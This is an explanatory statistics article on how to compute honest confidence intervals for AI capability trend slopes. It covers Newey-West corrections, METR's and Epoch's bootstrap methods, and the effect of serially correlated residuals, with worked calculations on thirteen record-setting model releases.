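# Newey-West standard errors, dynamic regression and honest confidence intervals for AI capability trends

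## What a capability trend line estimates and what an honest interval promises

A capability trend line is a straight line fitted to the scores of successive AI models, plotted against their release dates. People use the line for its slope, expressed as points per year or months per doubling. The line is often fitted to only a dozen or so releases, so the slope is uncertain, and analysts express that uncertainty as a standard error or a confidence interval.

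The textbook formulas for both assume that each release departs from the line independently of the others, which is doubtful for AI models. Econometricians have two standard remedies. One keeps the fitted line and recalculates its standard error to allow for the dependence. Whitney Newey and Kenneth West published the best-known version in 1987. The other, dynamic regression, includes the dependence in the model itself by using past scores to help explain the present one. Both work best with long, evenly spaced series such as quarterly economic output, and a dozen irregularly dated model releases are a harder case. Judging how well either remedy works there is easier with one data set, one fitted line and a clear idea of what the interval around the slope is for.

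### Two scales for capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) condenses a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard test sets, into a single score. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, publishes it, using an approach that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out to get round a practical problem: a single benchmark is informative only for the short time between models failing nearly all of it and passing nearly all of it. They give each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and fit all three so that

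$$\text{expected score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, for example, Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an expected score of 25% for a model at ECI 140 and 72% for one at 150. Since many models have taken several of the same benchmarks (the index combines 41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*), the fit can compare two models that never took the same one.

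The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary. Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so "14 points a year" means little unless compared with another rate on the same scale. Old scores can also change when new results come in, because Epoch estimates everything jointly. The index also assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues admit is false. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on one involving images.

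METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, measures capability in human working time instead. It pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred software tasks and records how long they take. For each AI model, it then fits a logistic curve relating the model's probability of success to the time a task takes humans. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses one half. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the AI usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person would.

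Time horizons have grown by multiplication, so analysts plot them on a logarithmic axis. If the horizon doubles every $d$ years, then $H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$, and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

$$\log_2 H(t) = \log_2 H_0 + t/d.$$

That is a straight line with slope $1/d$, measured in doublings per year, and the doubling time is one divided by the slope. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, which is a slope of 1.7 doublings a year. Because of the division, an interval that is symmetric for the slope is asymmetric for the doubling time. For example, a hypothetical interval of 1.7 ± 0.3 for the slope gives a doubling time of 7.1 months, with a range from 6.0 to 8.6.

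Equal steps on the log axis are not necessarily equal increases in difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks with a flexible curve and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. By May 2026, METR was also warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were growing and becoming harder to measure.

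Ho and colleagues found that a model's estimated capability predicts the logarithm of its time horizon fairly well ($R^2 = 0.85$), so a straight line in capability corresponds roughly to exponential growth in the time horizon. Epoch AI's rule of thumb, which dates from the index's launch, is that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon.

### Thirteen releases and one line

The series below comes from Epoch's table of ECI scores, from data that Epoch accessed on 1 September 2026. It begins with o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first two reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering), and includes only releases that scored higher than every earlier one. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, is absent because its score of 161.59 was below the 162.48 that Claude Fable 5 had already reached. The last column shows how far each release lies above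 or below the fitted line. That column and the slopes, standard errors and intervals that follow are new calculations from Epoch's scores, not Epoch's own figures.

| Release | Date | Days since 12 Sept 2024 | ECI | Distance from line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 Sept 2024 | 0 | 136.64 | −0.7 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 96 | 142.67 | +1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 200 | 144.63 | −0.4 |
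| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 216 | 147.06 | +1.4 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 271 | 147.51 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 329 | 150.00 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 390 | 150.29 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 432 | 153.06 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 455 | 155.07 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 511 | 156.22 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 539 | 158.55 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 588 | 161.71 | +1.6 |
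| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 635 | 162.48 | +0.5 |

The distances in the last column are residuals: the actual score minus the score on the line at that date. Ordinary least squares picks the line that makes the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. With $t$ for the date and $y$ for the score, and bars for averages, its slope is

$$b = \frac{\sum (t-\bar t)(y-\bar y)}{\sum (t-\bar t)^2}.$$

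For the thirteen releases, $b$ is 0.0388 points a day, or 14.2 points a year, which matches Epoch's rounded figure of 14. By the rule of thumb above, the time horizon doubles about every four months at this rate.

The formula weights each score in proportion to its date's distance from the average date, which here falls in early September 2025. One more point for o1-mini would lower the slope by 0.29 points a year, while one more point for GPT-5, near the middle of the series, would lower it by 0.02. The slope therefore depends mostly on the scores at the ends of the series, and Epoch's 90% interval for o1-mini's score is wide, from 133.0 to 138.0.

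The standard error of the slope estimates how much $b$ would vary if chance had dealt out different deviations from the same underlying line. The naive version is

$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\sum (t-\bar t)^2}},$$

where $s$ is the typical size of a residual: add up their squares, divide by 11 (thirteen observations minus the two quantities that define the line) and take the square root. Here $s$ is 1.16 points. With time in years the denominator is 1.84, and the naive standard error is 0.63 points a year. Releases that hug the line make it smaller, and so do dates that spread over a longer period.

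A 95% confidence interval extends a certain number of standard errors to either side of the slope. With plenty of data, that number is 1.96. With 11 degrees of freedom, it rises to 2.20 under the t distribution, which accounts for $s$ being an estimate. The interval is then 14.2 ± 1.4, or 12.8 to 15.6 points a year, which looks narrow for thirteen data points.

### Coverage, and when an interval is honest

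The 95% describes the procedure that produced the interval. If we could rerun the period from September 2024 to June 2026 many times, with the same underlying rate of progress and the same release dates but different luck in how good each model turned out, each rerun would give its own thirteen scores and its own interval. Coverage is the share of those intervals that contain the true slope. The period happened only once, so nobody can check coverage by counting. We have to derive or simulate it from an assumed process for the deviations, and the result is only as reliable as that assumption.

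The naive interval has exactly 95% coverage if the true trend is a straight line and the deviations from it are independent, equally variable and normally distributed. Independence is the most doubtful of these assumptions. Under positive serial correlation, observations close in time tend to deviate in the same direction, so residuals in date order tend to form runs above or below the line instead of switching sides at random. In the table, five of the six releases from o3-pro to GPT-5.3 Codex lie below the line and the last three all lie above it. Thirteen independent deviations could easily produce this pattern, but there is good reason to expect some correlation because consecutive releases often share a developer and much of their technology.

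Stretches are a particular problem for the slope. A lucky stretch near the end of the series tilts the whole line upward, which keeps the residuals for those scores small. The naive standard error is calculated from the residuals, so it barely reflects the added error in the slope. If correlation made the true spread of the slope twice the naive standard error, the interval would reach only 1.1 true standard errors to either side, and its coverage would be about 70%.

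Nobody knows the right process for AI releases, and an interval that works only if one has guessed it correctly is not worth much. This is where the statistical sense of "honest" comes in. Ker-Chau Li introduced the idea in 1989, in *Honest Confidence Regions for Nonparametric Regression*, and the econometricians Timothy Armstrong and Michal Kolesár have since turned it into practical intervals for regression problems. The analyst first declares a class $\mathcal{P}$ of processes that could have produced the data. An interval $C$ for the slope $\beta$ is honest at the 95% level if

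$$\inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \Pr\nolimits_P(\beta \in C) \ge 0.95,$$

or in words, if coverage is at least 95% under the least favourable process in the class. (Li's own version asks for this only as the sample grows large, which is little comfort with thirteen releases.) Good average performance does not count. A procedure with 99% coverage under nine processes and 80% under a tenth averages 97% and still fails.

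An interval is therefore honest only relative to a class of possible deviations from the trend. The naive interval of 12.8 to 15.6 is honest if the class contains only independent, normal deviations with equal variance, but probably not if it also includes deviations whose correlation fades slowly from one release to the next. A larger class requires a longer interval, and a class can easily be so large that the only honest interval contains every possible slope. A useful interval is short but still honest over a class that a sceptical reader would accept.

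Armstrong and Kolesár show why the data mostly cannot settle how large the class should be. In their problems, the class is typically a set of curves that bend no more than some stated amount. The data cannot safely supply that amount, because a sample that looks smooth could have come from a curve that bends where there happened to be no observations. The analyst therefore has to state the limit and defend it. With thirteen releases, the analyst has to do the same for how long a shock to AI progress lasts.

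### Three targets for one line

People use a line like this one to answer three different questions, and an interval that is honest for one can be badly wrong for another.

The interval of 12.8 to 15.6 points a year is for the past slope, the underlying rate at which the frontier rose between September 2024 and June 2026. The record itself rose from 136.64 to 162.48 in 635 days, or 14.9 points a year. Calculating that rise doesn't require a regression, and the only uncertainty in it comes from errors in measuring the scores. The confidence interval is for a steady rate that is assumed to underlie the scores, with luck accounting for the rest.

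Forecasting the next model's score is a different job and calls for a prediction interval. Recht (2026), in *Unimaginative Uncertainty*, complains that forecasters nearly always build these by assuming normally distributed errors and going out two standard deviations. The standard regression formula is a version of that recipe. For a release at date $t^*$, the standard error of the prediction is

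$$s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(t^*-\bar t)^2}{\sum (t-\bar t)^2}}.$$

The fractions under the root come from uncertainty about where the line is, and they shrink as data accumulate. The 1 represents the new model's random deviation from the line, which more data does not reduce. So a forecast of the next score can be quite imprecise even when the slope estimate is very precise.

Later releases allow a rough test. Extended to 9 November 2026, the line reaches 167.9, with a naive 95% prediction interval of 164.8 to 171.0. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 that day, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put its score at 174, more than four prediction standard errors above the line. The comparison is imperfect because Epoch had just changed its scoring method, which moved the stronger models' scores by about one point on average. Scores also shift between updates.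 GPT-6 Astra, the record holder before Fable 5.2, had 166 when Lee analysed it in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and 169 in the November newsletter. But a shift of one point, or even three, would not bring 174 inside the naive interval. (Epoch's own 90% band, built differently, reached almost exactly 174 that week.) Either the naive interval was too narrow or the frontier had started to rise faster, and we cannot tell which from a single release.

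Most of the public argument is about the future slope, or how fast capabilities will rise over the next year or two. The past slope answers that only if the rate stays the same, and the standard error formula does not test this assumption. Epoch's table also lists ten record-setting models without the reasoning feature, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The same arithmetic gives them a slope of 6.4 points a year, with a naive 95% interval of 3.7 to 9.1. Anyone who used that interval to forecast the following years would have missed the 14 points a year that reasoning models went on to gain. A better standard error might have widened the interval somewhat, but it would still have been an interval for the old rate. An honest interval for the future slope needs a class of processes in which the slope can change, with some limit on how often and by how much. The ECI record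 since 2023 offers about one such change to learn from.

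## How METR and Epoch compute the intervals they publish

METR and Epoch both use the bootstrap, rather than the naive formula, to compute an interval for the slope of their trend. They create many artificial data sets by drawing at random from the real one, repeat the whole calculation on each, and measure how much the slope varies. The interval covers only the uncertainty that comes from what they redraw. METR redraws its test tasks and Epoch redraws the data behind its index, but both keep the list of releases fixed.

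To see what this leaves out, split a release's distance from the true line into two parts and write its measured score as

$$y_i = \alpha + \beta t_i + u_i + e_i.$$

Here $u_i$ is the luck of the release, meaning how far the model's real capability lay above or below the trend, and $e_i$ is measurement error, meaning how far the tests missed that real capability. The fitted slope is a weighted sum of the scores, with weights $w_i = (t_i-\bar t)/\sum (t-\bar t)^2$, so its error is

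$$b - \beta = \sum w_i u_i + \sum w_i e_i.$$

The published slope intervals reflect only the second sum. They leave out the first, which contains the scatter of releases around the trend and any serial correlation in that scatter.

### METR's bootstrap over tasks

METR groups its tasks into families of similar ones, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, because a model that manages one task in a family tends to manage the others. The bootstrap in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* follows that structure. One round goes like this:

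1. Draw task families at random with replacement, so that some turn up twice or more and others not at all.
2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks in the same way, and within each task draw from the model's attempts, of which there are usually eight.
3. Fit each model's success curve to the redrawn results and read off its 50% time horizon.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release date, and record the doubling time.

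METR ran 10,000 bootstrap rounds and used the middle 95% of the results as its interval. For 2019 to 2025, the estimated doubling time was 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240 days.

Every round uses the same twelve frontier models and release dates. If METR could test those models on a million tasks of the same kind, each round would return nearly the same horizons and slope, and the interval would shrink to almost nothing. This would happen even if the models were scattered widely around the line, or if there were only three of them.

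METR did redraw the models in a separate sensitivity analysis of how the projected date of an AI with a one-month horizon responds to different sources of noise. This captures the scatter of releases, but drawing models one at a time breaks up any runs of releases above or below the trend, so it would still miss serial correlation. The paper also warns that most of its authors' uncertainty about that date comes from future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, neither of which the analysis includes.

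Human completion times stay fixed too, although they are rough. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR estimated that a single human attempt falls within a factor of about three of a task's "true" length 80% of the time. Where researchers had to guess the length, the factor is four. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The intervals for individual horizons widened by 14%, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation.

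The doubling time is more robust to errors in task length because the tasks range over a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, so misjudging many of them by a factor of two or three barely changes the slope of the trend. Errors that grow with task length are a bigger problem. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its updated suite, and if its guesses for the rest are mostly too high or mostly too low, the recent part of the trend will be biased in the same direction. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a related bias that can't be tested with the public data.

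### Whether all models share one draw of tasks

In each bootstrap round, METR could draw one set of tasks for all the models or a separate set for each. The choice affects the interval for the slope, and METR's descriptions suggest different choices. The original paper explains that errors in the horizons are highly correlated between models, since a draw of easy tasks raises every model's horizon, and concludes that the slope is more certain than any single horizon. That reasoning depends on a shared draw. The note on modelling assumptions describes a bootstrap done independently for each model, but it is discussing intervals for single horizons, so it may not describe how METR refits the trend.

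The draws are probably shared across models, because METR's published interval is wider than independent errors would produce. When METR updated its task suite, it published new horizons and intervals for six models that had set records between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. If the errors in those six horizons were independent, the slope would have a standard error of 0.22 doublings per year (a new calculation, not METR's). That gives an interval of about 113 to 155 days around METR's central estimate of 131 days for the doubling time, and including the other models in the trend would narrow it further. METR's interval is 107 to 161 days, which is about 30% wider when both are expressed in doublings per year.

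METR's argument that shared errors cancel holds only if the errors move all the models equally. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes and depends mainly on tasks that take minutes, while Opus 4.5's was over five hours and depends mainly on tasks that take hours. A draw that happens to include easy long tasks raises the horizons of o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 together and leaves GPT-4's where it was, which tilts the line. Sharing widens the interval because this tilt varies between draws. Measurement error can therefore be correlated between neighbouring releases too, and METR's bootstrap seems to capture that part of the correlation.

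### From Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1

METR calls its original measurements Time Horizon 1.0 and those from the updated task suite Time Horizon 1.1. The update is a rare chance to compare a published interval with the results after the tasks changed.

| | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Models measured | 33 | 14 |
| Doubling time since 2019, days | 195.8 [162, 223] | 196.5, using 1.0 horizons for models before 2023 |
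| Doubling time since 2023, days | 165.3 [129, 211] | 130.8 [107, 161] |
| Doubling time since 2024, days | 108.9 | 88.6 |

The doubling time for the whole period hardly changed. The doubling time for the period since 2023 fell by a fifth, because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57% while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Some of the difference may also come from a slightly different list of models.

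The new figure of 131 days lies just inside the old 95% interval, but METR explains why this is weaker support than it looks. The interval describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the new suite kept 155 of the original 170. METR revised 53 of those and left about two-thirds unchanged. With that much overlap, a move almost to the edge of the interval is large.

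METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so that the two suites measure slightly different trends. A bootstrap cannot account for that difference, because it only resamples tasks already in the suite. The interval is computed as if new tasks would be of the same kind, chosen by the same people with the same habits.

The choice of statistical method seems to matter less. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* refitted the 1.1 data with a Bayesian item response model in place of METR's two-stage calculation. Assuming exponential growth, it found a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. METR's interval is 3.5 to 5.3 months.

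The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues changed the tasks again, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities still grew exponentially, but the models did badly at work that needed judgment. For example, AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The intervals for 1.0 and 1.1 don't measure how fast models improve at this kind of work, because neither suite had enough of it to resample.

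### Epoch's 500 refits

Epoch uses 500 bootstrap samples of the Epoch Capabilities Index, each giving every model a slightly different score. It refits the frontier trend in each sample and records the slope. The 90% interval for the rate of progress runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of these slopes. As with METR, an index with no measurement error would produce 500 identical slopes and an interval of zero width, however unevenly the releases fell around the trend line.

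The ribbon that Epoch draws around its trend is a different interval, a forecast for the next record-setting model. Each refit $d$ supplies an intercept $a_d$, a slope $b_d$ and a typical residual $s_d$. Epoch centres a t distribution on each line and averages all 500, so that the probability of a score below $y$ at date $t$ is

$$F(y \mid t) = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{d=1}^{500} F_{\nu_d}\!\left(\frac{y - a_d - b_d t}{s_d}\right),$$

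where $F_{\nu_d}$ is the distribution function of the t distribution with the degrees of freedom from that refit. The ribbon covers the middle 90%. It includes the scatter of releases through $s_d$, which the slope interval does not.

Even so, the ribbon omits the square root that multiplies $s$ in the textbook prediction formula. This multiplier allows for chance deviations in the past data having shifted the fitted line, and would be 1.22 for a release in November 2026. Including it would widen the ribbon by only about 4% if the deviations were independent, because measurement error already accounts for much of the ribbon's width.

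The ribbon also shows roughly how wide the slope interval is. The $s_d$ part is equally wide at every date, so the extra width towards the ends must come from differences among the 500 lines. Working back from the widths that Epoch lists for each week, and treating the spread as roughly normal, gives the slope a standard error of about 1.6 points a year. The 90% interval reconstructed this way is about 12 to 17.5 points a year. The naive formula, applied to the same thirteen releases, gives 13.0 to 15.3. Epoch's interval is more than twice as wide as the naive one, even though it leaves out the scatter of releases that the naive one is built from.

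Measurement error in the index must therefore be large and mostly shared between models. If the errors in the thirteen scores were independent, Epoch's published intervals would imply a standard error for the slope of only 0.8. Much of the difference is probably because Epoch fixes its scale at two points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two scores have no error, and all the others move relative to them. All seven later record-setters score above 150. If a bootstrap sample stretches the top of the scale, their scores rise together and the line becomes steeper, but they stay about as close to it as before, so the naive standard error barely changes.

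Combining the naive standard error of 0.63 with Epoch's 1.6 to include the missing scatter gives 1.7, if the two are treated as independent. Even that counts some measurement error twice, because the residuals contain it too. If serial correlation doubled the 0.63, the total would be about 2.0, and Epoch's interval would need to be a quarter wider. The same correlation would require the naive interval to be twice as wide.

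Ho and colleagues published an earlier rate of 0.55 units a year on the index's original scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A year's progress at that rate is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Their main text doesn't explain how they calculated this interval, and they use more than one method elsewhere in the paper. For the error bars on individual models, they varied a model's capability until the fit became 5% worse. For the rate of algorithmic progress, meaning how fast the computing power needed for a given capability falls, they used the ordinary standard error of a fitted slope. If the 0.45 to 0.67 interval also came from an ordinary standard error, it includes the scatter of releases but misses most of the shared measurement error. If it came from a bootstrap of the scores, it includes the shared measurement error but misses most of the scatter. Its width can't be compared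 with that of Epoch's newer interval without knowing which method they used.

### The case for redrawing tasks and not releases

One argument for METR's and Epoch's practice is that the error they measure is large and can fail to show up in the residuals. METR's 1.1 estimate of Opus 4.5's horizon was 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. In a commentary for METR, one of the original paper's main authors admitted having no idea whether the model's true horizon was three and a half hours or six and a half. METR's note on modelling assumptions ranks the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of any choice about the analysis. Applying the naive formula to the published horizons would miss much of this uncertainty.

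One can also argue on principle for bootstrapping only the tasks. Nobody drew the record-setting releases between two dates from a larger pool, so one can regard them as a whole population, which has no sampling error. Similarly, a teacher who has measured every child in a class can state their average height without a confidence interval for sampling error. On this view, the fitted line summarises what happened, and the only doubt is whether the tests measured each model correctly, so a bootstrap over tasks is the right tool. Resampling the models would make little sense, because a resample could include o3 twice and leave out GPT-5.

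The argument is sound for describing the past, provided that the list is complete. Epoch's list is close to complete, at least for the models it scores, but METR's is not. METR warns on its measurements page that the results are not a complete record of the most capable models, and in May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a horizon. Which models METR tests depends partly on its staff's time and curiosity, so its trend does rest on a selection of releases.

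These intervals measure how different the slope might have been if the same models had faced other tests of the same kind. That may be all that matters to someone choosing between two benchmarks, but most people who quote a doubling time want the rate of the process that produced the models, and that process could have produced others. If a training run had failed, or a company had held a model back for two months, the points would have fallen elsewhere with the underlying rate unchanged. METR relies on such a process when it projects the trend to a one-month horizon. Epoch does too when it draws a ribbon for a model that does not exist yet, and it treats the scatter of past releases as chance when it does so. If the scatter is chance for the next release, it was also chance for the last thirteen, so an interval for the underlying rate has to include it.

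## Why the errors of successive releases are correlated, and how much this understates uncertainty

The naive standard error includes the scatter of releases around the trend line, but it assumes that their errors are independent. This is implausible for record-setting AI models. Developers build on their previous models, all models are scored on the same tests, only models that set records are included, and the true trend may not be a straight line. Most of these factors make neighbouring releases more likely to fall on the same side of the fitted line.

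### Where the correlation comes from

Developers rarely build a new model from scratch, and OpenAI made ten of the thirteen models in Epoch AI's series. o3-pro is o3 with more time to think, and it scored 0.45 points more. GPT-5 Pro is likewise GPT-5 with more time to think, and it scored 0.29 more. Any good or bad luck in developing o3 therefore carried over to o3-pro. Methods also spread between companies. Four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own, R1, which scored 139.72 against 135.77 for o1-preview. A lucky discovery can therefore lift a whole run of releases above the trend, until the trend catches up. This makes the errors positively correlated, with a correlation that fades over time, perhaps slowly.

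Product lines can also produce negative correlation. A company may alternate between small and full-sized models, or follow a big advance with a minor variant. o1-mini lies 0.7 points below the line, and the full-sized o1 lies 1.6 above it. o3 lies 1.4 above. o3-pro scored half a point higher than o3, but the line had risen two points by its release, so it lies 0.3 below. The first five releases in the series alternate between above and below the line.

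When models are scored on the same tests, a mistake in the tests or the scoring affects every model's estimate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a penalty term that had made all the fitted success curves slightly too shallow. The penalty tended to lower the time horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. When METR removed it in March 2026, recent models' estimated horizons fell by up to 20%, and those of earlier models changed less. Until then, the errors in recent models' estimates had all been in the same direction.

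Task lengths cause a similar problem. The longest estimates in a noisy set are usually exaggerated, so METR tried capping every task at eight hours. That cut recent horizons by 10–15% and affected older models less. A handful of tasks can also change the estimate substantially. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the whole suite and 7 hours 11 minutes without the public tasks, mostly because it did well on a few machine-learning optimisation problems. Any successor with the same strength would have its horizon raised in the same way.

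METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) points out that shared errors make comparisons between models somewhat more precise. This holds only if the errors move all the models' estimates about equally. Errors that grow with capability tilt the trend line instead, as happens when the long tasks sampled are unusually easy. These errors are a second source of negative correlation, because neighbouring models err in the same direction while models at opposite ends of the series err in opposite directions.

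Epoch's trend uses only record-setting releases, which *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes as the default in earlier work by both Epoch and METR. Because each release in the series must score higher than the last, the errors of successive releases are positively correlated even if the luck behind each release is independent.

o3 came out 16 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the trend line rises by only 0.6 points in that time. To set a record, o3 therefore had to score no more than 0.6 points lower than Gemini relative to the line. If it had scored lower, it would have been left out of the data instead of appearing as a low point. This happened to Claude Opus 4.5, which came out six days after Gemini 3 Pro and scored 4.3 points below the line. After a record well above the line, the next record must also be above the line or come late enough for the line to have risen.

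The filter also uses measured scores, so measurement error affects which models are in the series. GPT-5 Pro passed by 0.29 points, and the 90% interval for its score runs from 148.9 to 152.5. It also has the largest residual of the thirteen. Removing it lowers the typical residual $s$ from 1.16 points to 0.98 and the naive standard error of the slope from 0.63 to 0.54.

Epoch repeated its analysis on the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they had set records, and its broad conclusions held. This is reassuring about the shape of the trend, but it doesn't correct the standard error of a line fitted to records.

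If progress speeds up, a straight line fitted to it will be too low at both ends and too high in the middle, so the residuals will form long runs of the same sign even if chance plays no part. An extreme example is a single line fitted to all eighteen models that set an overall record, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5. GPT-4 lies 9.3 points above that line, and the next four record-setters lie between 3.5 and 4.2 points below it. Epoch attributes this pattern to a one-off jump and a faster trend when reasoning models arrived.

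Starting the series at o1-mini removes that break, but a gentler curve could remain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted straight, quadratic, power-law and saturating paths to METR's results, and all four did about equally well. Unlike luck, a curve would reappear if the period were rerun. If the trend is curved, the fitted slope is an average rate over the period, and runs of same-sign residuals are a sign of the wrong model.

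### What correlation does to the slope

Let $x_i$ be the date of release $i$ minus the average date, and $\varepsilon_i$ its total deviation from the true line, with variance $\sigma^2$. The error in the slope is then the weighted sum $\sum x_i\varepsilon_i/\sum x_i^2$, and the variance of a sum includes a term for every pair of its parts. If the correlation between two deviations depends only on the time between them, and we write it as $\rho(|t_i-t_j|)$, then

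$$\mathrm{Var}(b) = \sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_i\sum_j x_i x_j\,\rho(|t_i-t_j|)}{\left(\sum_i x_i^2\right)^2}.$$

Under independence, $\rho$ is zero for every pair of different releases. Only the terms with $i=j$ survive, and the formula shrinks to the familiar $\sigma^2/\sum x_i^2$. (Both versions treat the release dates as given, which the record filter makes slightly untrue.)

The sign of each extra term depends on where the two releases fall relative to the average date. If they are on the same side, $x_ix_j>0$, and positive correlation between their errors increases the variance of the slope because the errors tend to move that end of the line in the same direction. If they are on opposite sides, $x_ix_j<0$, and positive correlation reduces the variance because the errors tend to shift the whole line rather than tilt it. Negative correlation has the reverse effects. An error that pushes early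 scores down and late scores up therefore adds a lot to the variance, since it creates positive correlation within each side and negative correlation between the sides.

The correlation between two releases' errors usually fades as the time between them grows, so nearby pairs have the most effect and raise the slope's variance. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 came out 47 days apart, 229 and 276 days after the average release date. If the correlation between their errors is 0.58, that pair adds 16% to the slope's variance.

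A second error makes things worse. The naive formula has to estimate $\sigma^2$ from the residuals, which come out too small because the fitted line follows any lucky or unlucky stretch. On average,

$$E[s^2] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n-2}\left(n - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_j\rho_{ij} - \frac{\sum_i\sum_j x_ix_j\rho_{ij}}{\sum_i x_i^2}\right),$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is short for $\rho(|t_i-t_j|)$. The first subtraction is for the line's height and the second for its tilt. With independent deviations each is exactly 1, so the bracket equals $n-2$ and $s^2$ is right on average. Positive correlation makes both larger. The naive formula therefore leaves out the pair terms and also starts from too small a $\sigma^2$.

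### Two half-lives on the thirteen dates

To put numbers on this we need a form for $\rho$. A simple choice is a correlation that halves every $h$ days,

$$\rho(d) = 2^{-d/h},$$

which handles uneven gaps without any adjustment. Consecutive record-setters in the series are 53 days apart on average. A half-life of 60 days means that about half of one release's luck carries over to the next. A half-life of 180 days means that a good or bad stretch takes half a year to fade by half. Putting the thirteen dates into the two formulas gives these results, which are new calculations, like the others on this series:

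| Half-life of a deviation | Variance of the slope, relative to independence | Average $s^2$, relative to $\sigma^2$ | True standard error, relative to the naive one | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (independent) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 95% |
| 60 days | 2.11 | 0.70 | 1.7 | about 76% |
| 180 days | 2.44 | 0.35 | 2.6 | about 57% |

The fourth column is the square root of the ratio of the second column to the third. It compares the true standard error with the root mean square of the naive standard error across samples. In a particular sample, the naive standard error can be closer to the true one or further from it.

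Tripling the half-life barely changes the second column. With longer memory, the deviations of releases at the two ends of the series also become correlated. This shared deviation shifts the line up or down without changing its slope, which offsets much of the effect of the extra correlation between neighbours. Nearly all the further understatement of uncertainty comes from the residuals. At a half-life of 180 days, $s^2$ captures only about a third of the real variance. A series with very persistent deviations can therefore lie close to its fitted line, so a close fit may reflect persistence rather than a precise slope.

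The nominal interval extends 2.20 naive standard errors to each side, which is about 1.26 true standard errors with the 60-day half-life and 0.84 with the 180-day one. The approximate coverage figures are based on these widths and also allow for $s$ varying from sample to sample.

The ratios widen the interval around the actual estimate of 14.2 points a year from 12.8–15.6 to roughly 11.8–16.6 for 60 days and 10.5–17.8 for 180 days. Both wider intervals are still a little too short, because a less reliable $s$ requires a multiplier larger than 2.20. But even the 180-day interval lies far above the 6.4 points a year of the non-reasoning models, so correlation of this kind casts little doubt on the claim that progress was faster in the reasoning era. It casts much more doubt on a claim that the rate is 14 rather than 12 or 17.

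### Effective sample size

Climate scientists faced this problem long before anyone fitted lines to AI benchmarks. A warm season tends to follow a warm season, so sixty seasons of temperature data contain less information about a trend than sixty independent readings would. Their usual shortcut replaces the number of observations $n$ with a smaller effective number,

$$n_e = n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r},$$

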